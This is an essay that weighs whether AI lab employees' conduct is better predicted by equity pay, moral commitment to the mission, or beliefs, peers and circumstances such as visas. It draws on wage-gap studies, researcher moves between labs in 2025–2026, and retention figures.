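That result depends on the employer being able to commit to a mission before hiring. An employer who can pick the mission afterward will pick 0.2, and applicants who foresee this will ask for more money. Besley and Ghatak suggest that non-profit status, or a board of trustees to guard the mission, could make the commitment believable. A lab therefore has a commercial reason to adopt such safeguards, so their existence is weak evidence of the founders' own morals.

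The model is awkward to apply to AI safety because Ines's benefit depends on the project succeeding, so the more she cares, the harder she works to finish it. Someone committed to safety will sometimes want a project to be delayed or stopped. A committed workforce will restrain a lab only if staff see an unsafe release as a failure. Staff who think humanity benefits most from getting powerful AI soon are just as motivated, and they will push the lab to move faster.

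### How much pay people give up for a purpose

If the model is roughly right, workers should accept lower pay from an employer whose purpose they value. This discount is hard to measure because able people tend to get offers that are better in every respect. A 2004 study addressed this problem by comparing the offers received by postdoctoral biologists who each had several. Among offers to the same person, those with more room for science paid less. The study did not find this reliably without the within-person comparison. Comparing average pay at two AI labs could hide a discount in the same way, so testing whether Anthropic's staff accept one requires data on the offers each person turned down.

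A taste for science isn't a moral commitment. Publishing builds a reputation that can help a researcher's career later, and AI researchers might accept less money just to work with the most capable models.

The largest body of evidence on purpose and pay comes from Sweden, where Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) used administrative records of private-sector workers from 2001 to 2017 for *The Sustainability Wage Gap*. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability, then compared pay in the top fifth with the rest. The main analysis covers men, because military enlistment tests had measured their cognitive and other skills. Men in the most sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than otherwise similar men in other sectors in the same occupation and year.

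Hidden differences in ability don't seem to explain the pay gap. Among men who had worked in both kinds of sector, it was about 5%, whether Krueger and colleagues compared different men or the same man at different times. They also found no sign that shorter hours or later pay growth made up for the lower pay. The sector ratings are not ideal, because the raters had a median age of 24, mostly lived outside Sweden, and gave their opinions four years after the wage data ended. But ranking sectors by greenhouse gas emissions instead gave a similar gap of 6–7%.

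Another result is closer to the case of a lab that breaks a promise. Companies paid higher wages in years when bad news damaged their environmental, social or governance reputation. In the model, Ines's employer likewise has to raise her bonus once the mission is gone. Still, wage records don't show motives, and a company in trouble might have to pay more to keep people who simply fear for their jobs.

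Information about an employer can change how much pay people will accept. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested this in two experiments on online job markets, with workers who did not know they were in a study. In the first, 434 people stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents among those who had not, a difference that is only marginally significant. Workers with perfect approval ratings responded much more strongly, giving up most of the premium they otherwise demanded.

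In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who had read a message saying the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73.10 on average, 44% lower than the $130.59 average among the others. The gap depends partly on a few very high bids, and removing the extremes cuts the estimated effect from about $58 to about $30. The message also promised excellent service to customers, which may have impressed some bidders for other reasons.

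These results are weaker evidence for moral commitment than they look, because Burbano found signs that self-interest may explain them. In the first experiment, workers who inferred from the charity programme that the employer would treat them well asked for less money. Burbano told Columbia Business School that "even purely self-interested individuals prefer socially responsible employers". An engineer might likewise choose a lab with a reputation for integrity because she expects it to honour her share grant.

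Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared purpose directly with pay. They set up a real data-entry company and advertised in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied, and each received a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the letters' versions had four extra sentences, explaining that the company served charitable clients at cost because they made the world better. The higher wage raised applications by about 32%, and the four sentences raised them by about 24%. (The abstract equates the message with a 36% pay rise, but on these figures it did about three quarters as much as the rise from $11 to $15.)

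The experiment also separated the effect on who applied from the effect on how people worked once hired. Every worker, however recruited, saw a message about charitable clients on alternate days. On those days people worked faster and took less idle time, with no loss of accuracy. Hedblom and colleagues estimated, using a statistical model, that the charitable advertisement had also attracted people who were already more productive. The experiment therefore gives some support to both parts of the case for moral commitment, sorting and effort, but it covered only ten days of work examining street photographs.

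The sums are small by the standards of AI labs. A discount of 8% on Anthropic's average pay cost of $1.28 million a year would be about $100,000. A person who would give that up each year for a purpose might not forfeit $2 million for it all at once. The evidence that purpose affects where people work is much stronger than the evidence that it governs how they act in a crisis.

### What happens to the motive when the money is large

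Besley and Ghatak treat a worker's motivation as fixed, but note that others, including the economist Bruno Frey, think payment can change it. Payment that weakens a moral motive is said to crowd it out. In an experiment from 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and came to see lateness as a service with a price.

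Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found something similar in a Swiss village that was a candidate site for nuclear waste. About half of the residents they surveyed would accept the facility. When the question included compensation, only about a quarter would.

An AI lab might do the same to its staff. Someone who joined to prevent a disaster could begin to see the work as trading labour for shares, and stop asking whether it still prevents one. The day-care result suggests that the old motive might not return after the shares are sold. Its loss would be hard to detect from output, since large payments can increase effort even as they displace the original reason for it. In a separate experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini found that students paid a tiny amount for each correct answer did worse on a test than unpaid students, while those paid more did better than both.

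Hedblom and colleagues provide some evidence against a simple version of this worry. In their experiment, the higher wage and the charitable message reinforced each other, so better pay did not cancel the message's appeal. But the wages were only $11 and $15 an hour, and nobody knows how the result would carry over to a workforce in which the typical person may have $10 million.

Wealth could strengthen the influence of moral commitment relative to money, because an extra million matters less to someone who already has ten. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, an engineer with $500,000 in savings who gives up another $2 million forgoes ln(2.5/0.5), or 1.61 units of satisfaction. A colleague with $10 million who gives up the same amount forgoes ln(12/10), or 0.18 units, about a ninth as much. If both care equally about the mission,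 the richer one should be far more willing to resign over it.

If wealth frees people to follow their principles, staff who have just been able to sell their equity should become more likely to object or leave when the lab breaks a commitment. If payment has crowded out their principles, they should object no more than before. A count of departures alone would not distinguish these explanations, because some people retire once they are rich. It would help to know whether departures cluster after broken commitments, and whether those who leave take related work for less money.

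The composition of the workforce may also change. *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) sets out a later model with motivated and selfish workers, in which socialisation shapes motivation over time. A lab that doubles its staff in a year depends heavily on that process. Newcomers may adopt the lab's purpose from their colleagues, or they may come to outnumber the veterans who hold it.

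### From stated values to conduct

Many lab staff say they care about safety, but psychologists have long known that such statements can be poor guides to behaviour. In a 1969 review, Allan Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above 0.3. If half of a lab's staff say they are worried and half of all staff object to a risky launch, a correlation of 0.3 implies that 65% of the worried staff object, as do 35% of the others. Knowing what staff say would help predict who objects, but many predictions about individuals would be wrong.

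Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that a general attitude predicts a specific action poorly, while an attitude towards that action predicts it much better. "Would you help to train a model that had failed its safety tests?" is therefore a better survey question for predicting conduct than "Are you worried about AI?", though the answer is still hypothetical. Burbano notes that hypothetical answers often fail to match real choices, especially choices about helping others, and used real jobs for that reason.

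A sincere moral commitment can also lead to worse conduct. In moral licensing, people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. List and Momeni tested this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers. When the employer introduced good works, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. An earlier study by Hedblom, List and colleagues had found that a similar message made people work harder. The effect of an employer's good works on its staff evidently depends on details that no one has identified.

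At a lab, staff might feel licensed to accept a rushed safety test because they think "we are the responsible ones". This is speculative, since the workers in the experiment cheated their employer out of some effort, which is very different from endangering the public on the employer's behalf. If it does happen, the staff most prone to it would be those who take the most pride in having chosen the better lab.

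The object of the commitment also matters. Besley and Ghatak define a mission broadly enough to include who the boss is, so an engineer who adores her chief executive counts as motivated even if she never thinks about humanity. Loyalty to colleagues would affect her work in much the same way. She would accept less money, stay late and defend the lab in public, just as someone devoted to its stated purpose would. But when the lab's interests conflict with the public's, the loyal engineer stays to help her friends through a bad year, while one committed to the public might leave for a government safety institute at a fraction of the pay.

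## The case that beliefs, peers and circumstances predict conduct better than either

On a third view of lab staff, even an outsider who knew exactly how much an engineer cares about money and about humanity would predict her conduct badly. Two engineers with identical motives can act in opposite ways if one believes the world is safer with her lab in front and the other doesn't. Both may also end up doing what their colleagues do or what their visas allow.

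### When helping the lab win looks like a duty

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how financial and moral motives can merge. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026. He thinks the company was founded on a sincere belief that the world would be better off if advanced AI were built by people who understood its dangers.

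An employee who accepts that premise has an altruistic reason to keep the lab ahead of its rivals. Staying ahead requires customers, capital and better models, so raising the company's value becomes part of the duty. A safety measure that might make the lab lose its lead then seems morally as well as commercially harmful. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification seemed to be needed for any decision that risked falling behind.

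Zarkesh sees the same reasoning in the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The pursuit of profit could explain these steps, but so could a sincere belief among the company's leaders that the careful lab must not fall behind. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work, so this belief makes caution harder but still possible.

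In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why he left a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He joined even though he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in such a disaster. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may build it otherwise. He also thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading lab can do, such as studying the most capable models and publishing evidence of danger.

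Carlsmith acknowledges that a high salary and equity could distort his judgement, and says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. When a reader objected to his taking equity at all, he replied that he planned to accept it for now, for reasons that included the donations it could fund, security, freedom and helping his family. He doesn't attribute the choice to a single motive, and an outsider sees only that he took a job with valuable equity, which someone who cared only about money would also have done.

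### The belief that would pull the motives apart

The motives separate when helping the lab win no longer seems to make the world safer. Suppose an engineer, Maya, has $2 million of unvested shares. Let *a* be the probability of catastrophe, in her opinion, if her lab leads, and *r* the probability if a rival leads. Her work raises her lab's chance of leading by *d*, but it also speeds up the whole race, which adds *h* to the risk. Staying makes the world safer only if

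> d × (r − a) > h

If *a* is 10%, *r* is 20%, *d* is one percentage point (generous for one engineer) and *h* is 0.04 percentage points, her work lowers the risk by 0.1 points through the race and raises it by 0.04 points through speed. Moral commitment and money both give her reason to stay, so her staying has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Now suppose she gets to know people at the rival lab and lowers *r* to 13%, below the break-even value of 14%, while her opinion of her own lab stays the same. The benefit falls to 0.03 points, which is less than the harm. Her moral commitment now gives her a reason to leave, although her shares still give her a reason to stay.

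Zarkesh describes a change of this kind. As he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns about AI, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work was harmful. Anthropic's value was rising steeply in 2026, so his changed belief can explain the timing of his departure in a way that his growing stake can't. But this is one person's account, written after the event. He may also have had enough vested equity to leave comfortably, and he says his reservations grew stronger during hundreds of conversations after he left.

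Employees also differ in which belief decides whether they stay. Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic made the world better. Carlsmith thinks it probably does, but says this is not decisive for him as long as his own work there does good. He says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wants to, and thinks that if he does leave, the most likely reason is that he could do better work elsewhere. Asking whether an employee believes in the company is therefore too vague to predict whether they will stay.

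Staff reactions to a choice that lowers the value of the shares without reducing the lab's lead would help distinguish moral from financial motives, even if nobody's beliefs changed. An agreement that slowed every lab equally might be such a choice. Staff who care about their lab's lead for the world's sake should welcome it, but staff who care about the share price might not.

Real proposals are more complicated, because each favours some labs over others. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which could serve as a common yardstick for limiting progress. Zarkesh calls this an act of good faith, but adds that OpenAI may believe the measure suits its competitive position. He also thinks Anthropic may have trouble separating its reasonable objections to such a scheme from its commercial ones. An Anthropic engineer who opposed the scheme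 could be trying to protect the public, the lab's lead or the value of her shares.

### Colleagues, visas and computers

Beliefs about rivals spread among people who work together. Zarkesh says biases are especially hard to recognise when the intelligent, well-intentioned people around you share them, and that he saw the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after leaving. According to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there. He now urges former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry. Before his first day, Carlsmith expected the same pressure and planned to stay in touch with people who held other views.

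Some evidence suggests that opinions about AI differ by workplace. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that AI could trigger explosive growth by automating its own development. Only seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies at the time, and four more had previously done so. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some participants through recommendations.

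The split over whether to expect explosive progress fits a peer effect, but people who expect such progress may also be keener to join a lab. It fits the money view too, because lab staff own shares that would gain from such progress. Interviewing the same people before they joined and again two years later would show whether their expectations changed.

Colleagues can also change what people do without changing what they believe. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small differences between the members of two groups can lead the groups to act very differently. Suppose 100 engineers are deciding whether to sign an open objection to a product launch. One will sign alone, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the engineer who waits for 99 signatures. Each signature prompts the next until all 100 have signed. But if the engineer who needed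 one earlier signature needs two instead, only the first engineer signs.

The two groups have almost identical motives, but one produces 100 signatures and the other only one. A survey of how much these engineers cared about safety or money would not have predicted the difference, and neither would knowing in general that peers matter. The number of colleagues who have already signed becomes a useful predictor only once signing has begun.

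Fear of exclusion can push people towards misconduct as well as conformity. In *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations*, Barends, Capezio and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on unethical behaviour in ordinary workplaces. People who valued belonging and feared exclusion by their group were more likely to do something wrong for the organisation's benefit, such as withholding information from the public. This effect was moderate, as was the link between greed and misconduct. Having a ready justification had a large effect, and "if we slow down, someone worse will win" is one that AI lab staff could easily use.

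That ranking is less reliable than it looks. Barends and colleagues included only studies that found medium or large effects, so the review can't show how strong each factor usually is. They also left out research on whistleblowing, which is among the most relevant kinds of conduct here. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research, likewise traces unethical choices to the person, the issue and the organisation. But its abstract calls for more research that examines these causes together, which is needed to compare them fairly.

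Some circumstances have little to do with values. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. If she has a child in school, she may worry more about that deadline than about her next vesting date. A researcher who studies the largest models needs computing power that few employers can provide. If he loses faith in his lab, he may move to a rival because a university couldn't support his work.

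Immigration rules offer a way to measure how much visas constrain staff. The date an employee gets permanent residence depends heavily on her country of birth and hardly at all on her opinion of her employer. If visas keep people quiet, staff should become more willing to object, or to quit after a dispute, once they get permanent residence. A sudden change in conduct with no change in shares or stated beliefs would be good evidence that circumstances had been holding them back.

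### What goes with responsible practice

Managers control another part of an employee's circumstances. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied people in product management, who help decide what a team builds and prepare it for release. They interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people online. The survey asked which of eight responsible practices respondents followed when they used generative AI, from protecting private data to auditing the tools. It also asked whether their employer had each of four things.

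| What the employer had | Practices with a statistically significant link | Range of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who expressed commitment to responsible AI | 8 of 8 | 1.94 to 4.42 |
| Stated principles | 8 of 8 | 1.83 to 7.06 |
| A policy on generative AI | 8 of 8 | 2.20 to 14.44 |
| Clear incentives to use it responsibly | 6 of 8 | 1.55 to 4.14 |

An odds ratio of 4.42 would take a practice from 20% of respondents to about 52%. The analysis controlled for company size and industry.

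The apparent advantage of leadership and principles over incentives is weak evidence that incentives matter less, because the differences are small for a survey of 303 people. The two incentive links that fell short of statistical significance, with protecting privacy and with documenting data and models, were both positive, at 1.55 each. The link between principles and protecting privacy was significant but only slightly stronger, at 1.83.

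The survey also asked about rewards for acting responsibly, which is a different question from whether people with more equity behave worse. In the interviews, product managers said that the job's ordinary rewards worked against responsible conduct. One said that promotions were closely tied to releasing products. Smith and colleagues found that incentives were most strongly linked to practices that take a lot of resources, such as audits. A manager can't audit a model without time, tools and permission, however much she cares.

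Some interviewees assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. Each person then feels less responsible, much like the shareholders in Hart and Zingales's example. An engineer at a lab with a large safety team could likewise assume that dealing with her doubts is someone else's job.

The study has limits that matter for AI labs. Respondents reported both their employer's conditions and their own good behaviour, so conscientious employees may simply have been more aware of their company's principles. Fewer than half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and about a fifth worked in information technology. Few, if any, are likely to have worked at a leading AI lab. Some interviewees were recruited through a large Californian technology company and others through earlier interviewees, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.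 Google funded the research.

### How the other two positions reply

Defenders of the money view can argue that a financial stake may lead people to believe in their own lab. Maya's estimate of *r* is a guess about people she hardly knows, and she has the same reason to guess high as Daniel had to decide that his lab was responsible. If most staff at every lab thought their own employer was the safest leader, most of them would be wrong. But that pattern wouldn't prove that equity caused the error, because people tend to join the lab they already trust.

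Zarkesh admits to motivated reasoning but describes a stake in identity rather than money. He writes that people whose identities rest on altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. An unpaid volunteer could feel the same discomfort. If owning shares sustains people's belief that their work isn't harmful, that belief should weaken after they sell, even if they keep their jobs. If self-respect and colleagues sustain it, it should survive the sale and weaken after they leave. Zarkesh's experience fits the second pattern, though he may have sold shares around the time he left.

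Financial incentives could also explain some of the evidence about workplaces. Managers decide who gets promoted, so an employee who follows a committed leader may be protecting her pay. The merging of motives also doesn't explain the conduct of staff who never cared about the mission. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new hires had not come for the company's mission. His worry doesn't show how many such people there are, but if there are many, a friendlier view of OpenAI will not make them quit.

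Defenders of moral commitment can use the same point. Maya's new opinion of the rival gives her a reason to leave only if she cares about catastrophe. Someone who doesn't care about it would stay at any value of *r*. Beliefs therefore determine what a committed person does, but they don't replace the commitment. I think this is right, so a survey that covered only motives or only beliefs would miss the people whose conduct is about to change.

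People who think moral commitments are the better predictor can also point to the importance of leadership in the product-manager study, since leaders' moral commitments may shape what everyone below them does. But the survey asked only whether leaders had expressed a commitment, which they can do to please customers.

Carlsmith published his beliefs, and several conditions for leaving, before he started at Anthropic, which makes his own case easier to judge. If one of those conditions is met and he gives up equity to leave, it will be much harder to argue that he made up his reasons afterwards. He took the job partly for moral reasons, but he is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would seriously hurt its business.

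## Hiring, pay offers and moves between labs

When two labs bid for the same researcher, the choice can reveal more about motive than a decision to stay, because the researcher has to turn something down. But outsiders need to know what both offers were worth to interpret the choice, and they rarely do. The most expensive bidding began in the summer of 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, started hiring for its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

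### Meta's offers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers personally. In a memo that Fortune (2025) published that July, he listed people who had accepted, including Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, and Trapit Bansal, who had helped to create OpenAI's o-series models. The list does not show how many people declined. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

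The evidence on refused offers is thin. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* quotes a June 2025 post whose writer said Meta was offering more than $2 million a year and still losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic. The post's writer had heard of about three such cases that week.

The best-known refusal is Andrew Tulloch's. After 11 years at Meta, he moved to OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Next Web (2026) says he left for Meta in October 2025 with a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years. But according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by 杨 (2026) in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, he turned that offer down and joined some months later for an undisclosed sum. The $1.5 billion was also a maximum that assumed the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Meta had reportedly bid only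 about $1 billion for the whole of Thinking Machines, so the guaranteed part of Tulloch's offer was probably much smaller than $1.5 billion.

Andrew Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, after about eleven months. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reports that he delayed leaving until Meta had launched its new AI models and assistant, and that his reasons were unclear. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) reports that he went to Anthropic to make its models train and run more efficiently. Anthropic listed its shares two months later. Without knowing the terms of either job, we can't count his move as evidence for either financial incentives or moral commitments.

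Other recruits left much sooner. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) names three who had left by the end of August 2025, including one from the small core team. According to TipRanks, Business Insider counted at least eight departures in the division's first two months, but most were Meta veterans, not new recruits. Later reports cover departures one at a time, so there is no reliable figure for the share of 2025 recruits who had left by late 2026.

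Dario Amodei declined to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that his staff were staying anyway. He didn't say how many of them had received offers.

Refusing Meta was not necessarily a financial sacrifice either. Suppose that Meta offers an engineer named Priya $2 million a year in cash for four years, or $8 million in total. Anthropic offers her a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $2.4 million at the current price, vesting over the same four years. On paper that is $4 million, half as much. But Priya will earn more at Anthropic if the share price rises by a factor of more than

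> (8 − 1.6) ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.7

If the value of her shares quadruples, as Anthropic's total value roughly did between February and November 2026, she ends up with $11.2 million. Her refusal would be strong evidence of moral commitment only if she had expected the shares to do much worse than that.

### The moves of 2026

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost much of its founding group. By April 2026, five members had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Next Web. Young labs struggle to match the cash that the largest companies pay, and candidates may see a start-up's shares as riskier (Fortune, 2026). The larger companies also have far more computing power, so a researcher who cared only about running big experiments might have made the same move.

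Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Barret Zoph, another co-founder who had returned to OpenAI, left for Google the same month. Someone who changes labs this often seems unlikely to be devoted to any one lab's stated purpose. They may want money, or they may be committed to a line of research and go wherever conditions for it are best.

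When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, she said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused role. This explanation has little to do with money or morality, and an outsider who knew her finances and her views on AI risk would have missed it. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. That move is compatible with her explanation, since a research job can be narrower than running a company.

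Google lost two of its most famous researchers in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models, announced on June 18 that he was joining OpenAI. The next day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Reports of the moves focus on where the two researchers went, so most of the evidence about why they moved is indirect.

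Shazeer had left Google before, in 2021, because it would not release a chatbot he had helped to build. Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought him back, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). His new employer had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so a financial motive is possible, but another fortune probably matters less to someone who has already made one. His first departure suggests that he cares about getting technology into use, a conviction about AI that could easily conflict with caution.

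Jumper's old team was already breaking up. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites a report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors over the previous year, some to its commercial model, Gemini. By August, 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. Two of them, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic, which fits the view that colleagues influence where people work. It could also mean all three disliked the same changes at DeepMind.

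Five current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures:

- cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft
- the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed
- frustration with Google's position in the AI race
- falling morale

One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. These people felt that their employer had abandoned its purpose of open-ended science. Their complaint resembles the taste for science that an earlier study found among biologists, and it is weak evidence of how they would act if safety were at stake.

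Axios reports that some researchers expect AI to take over more of the work of building AI, and want to sell their expertise while it still commands a premium. Two people who care equally about money may therefore behave differently, because the one who expects automation sooner has more reason to take the highest offer now.

Most of what outsiders know about these motives comes from reporters' conversations with a few people willing to talk. A sound survey would ask many researchers to choose between pairs of job offers that differed in pay, computing power, freedom to publish and safety practices. Their choices would show how much pay they would give up, at least hypothetically, for each of the other three.

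### What the retention figures measure

Figures that cover thousands of employees don't rely on famous names. The most recent, compiled in August 2026, come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It compared how many people joined and left each lab.

An older and more widely quoted set of retention figures comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), whose database covers more than 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figures give the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later.

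| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

Anthropic looks far better than OpenAI on Zeki's measure, but some of the gap comes from its faster growth. A lab that is hiring quickly will have many arrivals per departure even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. If *g* is yearly growth and *R* is the number of arrivals per departure, the number of people who leave in a year, as a share of staff at the start of it, is

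> g ÷ (R − 1)

This gives departure rates of about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025. By these figures, OpenAI loses people at about three times Anthropic's rate, a smaller gap than the one between their ratios of 5.7 and 22. If Anthropic had grown at DeepMind's 27% and still lost people at 7%, its ratio would have been about 4.7.

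Low turnover at Anthropic could reflect commitment to its mission, but it could also reflect staff waiting for their shares to vest. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If he is right, and if Anthropic's shares start to vest after a year, as Ruth's did, more than half of its staff would lose their entire initial grant by leaving now. That would give even employees with no interest in the mission a strong reason to stay until their shares start to vest.

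SignalFire avoids that problem by following people for two years. But its figures describe staff who joined before most of today's employees, and before the largest pay offers. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is also only two percentage points, which would be three people in a group of 150 hires. The comparison with Meta is even less certain, because SignalFire (2026) left Meta's AI staff out of its next report, saying that LinkedIn doesn't list them separately from the rest of the company.

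Whether 80% is unusually high depends on the benchmark. Tom's Hardware puts the two-year average for the technology industry at 40% to 50%, but SignalFire's 2026 report gives yearly turnover among engineers of about 9%, which would leave 83% after two years. That figure probably includes many long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often than new hires, so 83% is a high benchmark. Even so, Anthropic's retention may not need a special explanation.

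The direction of movement between labs favours Anthropic more clearly. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire said it expected some of this, because Anthropic was a fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team. In Zeki's newer data, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic should have been much further ahead of Meta if concern about safety had driven most of these choices, and Meta should probably have come first if cash had.

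Neither dataset records why people left or whether they wanted to, so a count of departures can treat people whom a company let go the same as people who quit in disgust. In October 2026, for example, Meta ended its arrangement with Virtue AI, whose staff it had recently brought in to work on safety. A spokesperson said it "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so it may miss some of the moves that attract the most attention.

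### Does Anthropic get its staff for less?

If Anthropic's staff value its mission more than they would value a rival's, they should be willing to work there for less. Yet the engineer Gergely Orosz noted in The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab, including OpenAI. Some critics conclude from such comparisons that safety can't matter much to most of Anthropic's employees.

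One reply is that Anthropic recruits from a smaller pool. Suppose safety-minded researchers will take 20% less than their best offer elsewhere. An ordinary lab can fill its jobs with people whose best outside offer is $1 million. A lab that hires only safety-minded people has fewer candidates, so to fill as many jobs it has to attract some whose best outside offer is $1.25 million, and they accept $1 million. Both labs then pay the same, although the safety-minded hires have each given up a fifth of what they could have earned. If committed people also do better work, competition for them could push pay higher still.

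This is possible, but pay would come out equal only if the two effects cancelled almost exactly, and Anthropic would pay more only if scarcity outweighed the discount. It is also unclear why screening for motivation should require higher pay, since employers with an inspiring purpose can often offer worse conditions and still find enough applicants.

Anthropic's growth offers a simpler explanation. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people would work there for $800,000 because of its mission, and that everyone else wants the market rate of $1 million. The lab can pay $800,000 while it needs only 700 people, but once it needs 3,000, it has to offer $1 million to fill the remaining jobs. If it makes similar offers for similar work, the 1,000 committed staff also get $1 million, and the visible discount disappears even though they would still accept $800,000.

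Some of Anthropic's practices fit this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reports that the company has a standard process for setting pay and doesn't negotiate, so candidates can't offer to work for less. According to Fore, Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies in August 2026, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company's senior recruits that year included Meta's former head of data centre construction. A company hiring on this scale has probably run out of candidates who would take a pay cut to make AI safer.

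The small-pool explanation implies that nearly everyone at Anthropic is making a sacrifice, while the growth explanation implies that a committed minority would have made one but no longer has to. We can't tell from average pay which is right, but the second seems more likely to me. If so, the critics could be right about most employees, even though high pay alone doesn't show that they are.

### The culture interview

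Amodei has apparently reached a similar conclusion about recent hires. An unnamed source told Axios in July 2026 that he worries they come for the money. This is one person's second-hand account, but if it is accurate, it is moderately good evidence, because a chief executive preparing to sell shares has little to gain from admitting that worry.

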